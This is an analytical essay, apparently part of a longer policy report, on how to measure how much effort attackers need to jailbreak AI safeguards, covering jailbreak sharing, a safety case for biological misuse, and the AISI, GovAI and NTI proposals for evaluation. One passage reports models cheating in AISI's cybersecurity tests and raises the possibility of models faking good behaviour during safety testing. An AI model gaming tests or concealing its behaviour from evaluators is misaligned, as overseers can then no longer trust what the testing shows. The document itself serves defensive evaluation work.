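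A developer should probably expect some sharing of jailbreaks. If 82 attackers each find a jailbreak and each has a 1 in 50 chance of posting it, the chance that at least one does is 81%. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful intent may also find and share jailbreaks, which raises the chance further.

The paper's hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after launch. Its red team searches for new attacks for months and watches for jailbreaks that others post or sell. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

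To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the limit because the simulated novices needed a long time to complete their projects. A one-month response would then leave two months to notice the jailbreak. However, the three-month figure comes from example settings, and the researchers call the one-month response time arbitrary. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm quickly. That could rule out such a case for some cyberattacks, and AISI has recently found many of its universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

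### What no challenge can supply

A jailbreak challenge can help estimate E(r), the time that safeguards add, but not the number of real attackers, how long they would persist, or how much damage a successful attack would do. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate these. A contestant who stops after 11 hours because the prize isn't worth more of their time provides little evidence about how long a criminal who expects a large ransom would persist.

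The number of attackers may also depend on the model. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but a very helpful assistant might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. They accept that some of their six main assumptions are false and say that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. To do that here, the developer would have to guess how many extra people the assistant might attract.

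Estimating how much an unguarded model helps is also difficult. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could have missed one, and there were signs of a benefit on some steps. AISI's study of written protocols found a large benefit. A developer could assume almost no benefit or a large one, depending on which study it trusted, and newer models may help more than either study suggests.

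The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. Clymer and colleagues defended this partly by saying that the models of 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cybersecurity ability. Cheating on a test of skill is different from hiding a willingness to help attackers, but developers can no longer simply reuse the 2025 argument for a new model.

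### Are the numbers too precise?

A figure like 0.8 extra attacks per year depends on many guesses and can be far less certain than it looks. Suppose the developer multiplies four estimates, each with a 95% range from a third of the stated value to three times it. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the 95% range for the result extends a factor of about nine in either direction, from 0.09 to 7 attacks per year.

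Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Choosing the most cautious value for every input would make the calculation less likely to understate the risk, but they warn that tests can then "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The better defence is that relying on a bare pass or fail involves similar guesses, but leaves them unstated. Judging Fable 5 safe enough to release because 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak requires assumptions about how many people would attack it and how hard they would try. When the calculation is written out, a critic can change one of those assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the ransomware example, changing the assumption about how quickly attackers give up is alone enough to reverse the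 conclusion.

I would trust such a calculation more for comparing two plans, such as blocking shared jailbreaks within three days or within a month, than for showing that the total risk is below a limit. Many of the uncertain inputs are the same in both plans, so their errors partly cancel. A claim about the total needs a wide margin. In the example, with the faster drop in persistence and no sharing, a safeguard that takes 92 hours to defeat just meets the limit of one extra attack per year. To stay below the limit even if the risk estimate is nine times too low, the safeguard would have to take about 180 hours to defeat.

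### Two proposals for common rules

Published in February 2025, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the other safeguards working.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either doing some of the testing or checking the results.
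4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

AISI would also like developers to show the final justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version. Clymer and colleagues follow these steps in their safety case and take many of their rules for red teams from the guidance on evidence.

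The steps leave each developer to set its own requirements, so two companies could both follow them and reach very different standards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from an AI policy research organisation, tries to make the results comparable. Its seven recommendations are, in short:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests.
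2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major version of the product separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
4. Specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even if it stays within the same broad capability category.
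5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment and to changes in the safeguards.
6. Give vetted researchers access to more capable help as models improve.
7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers face fewer restrictions.

BioTIER is the kind of shared benchmark that the first recommendation calls for. Experts wrote 398 biology requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues hope that common boundaries will stop attackers from collecting different pieces of dangerous information from different models. But the benchmark tests only direct requests, so a model could score perfectly and still be jailbroken in ten minutes. The second recommendation is meant to address that weakness.

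AISI and GovAI agree that safeguards need reassessment after launch and that an assessment should cover more than the model's refusals. They differ more on what counts as enough, with AISI asking developers to justify their own requirements and GovAI wanting results that outsiders can compare. The table shows how their proposals and the example safety case treat three details that can change an effort figure considerably.

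| Proposal | Attacker skill | Access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's principles | The developer names the attackers it is defending against | The developer lists the controls on who can use the system | The safeguards planned for release, tested together or separately and reassessed regularly |
| Clymer and colleagues' safety case | Testers are more skilled on average than the novices they represent | Testers know and can use at least as much as a novice | Safeguards no stronger than the released ones, with testing continuing after launch |
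| GovAI's recommendations | Proposed "safeguard levels" would help judge protection against different kinds of attacker | Separate reports for customers with different levels of access | Every major version of the product |

GovAI has only sketched its safeguard levels and says its recommendations aren't a complete way to judge whether safeguards are adequate. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a pass mark, but Timm and colleagues say a full safety case needs deep risk modelling.

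### What an effort figure should include

A working group run by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is developing ways to compare biological tests across organisations. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes what a test examines from what its findings can establish. For example, a test of a bare model can't support the same conclusions as a test of a finished product or of people using one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Results from such tests could help a developer estimate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards.

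For other people to use an attack-effort figure in a safety case, they need to know:

- the exact model and safeguards, the test date, and any changes during or after the test;
- the harmful requests, the threshold for success, and whether anyone checked that the answers were correct and useful;
- the testers' number, skill, pay and experience with similar systems;
- what the testers could see, and whether they faced bans or repairs;
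- the hours each tester spent, including those who failed, with preparation listed separately;
- the number of queries and the amount of computing that automated tools used;
- how many requests the testers had got answered at each point, as well as the time to the first success;
- how long another person would need to reuse the attack, and how quickly the developer blocked it.

AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours leaves out several of these details, including the names of the systems, so an outsider can't use either time in a safety case for a particular product.
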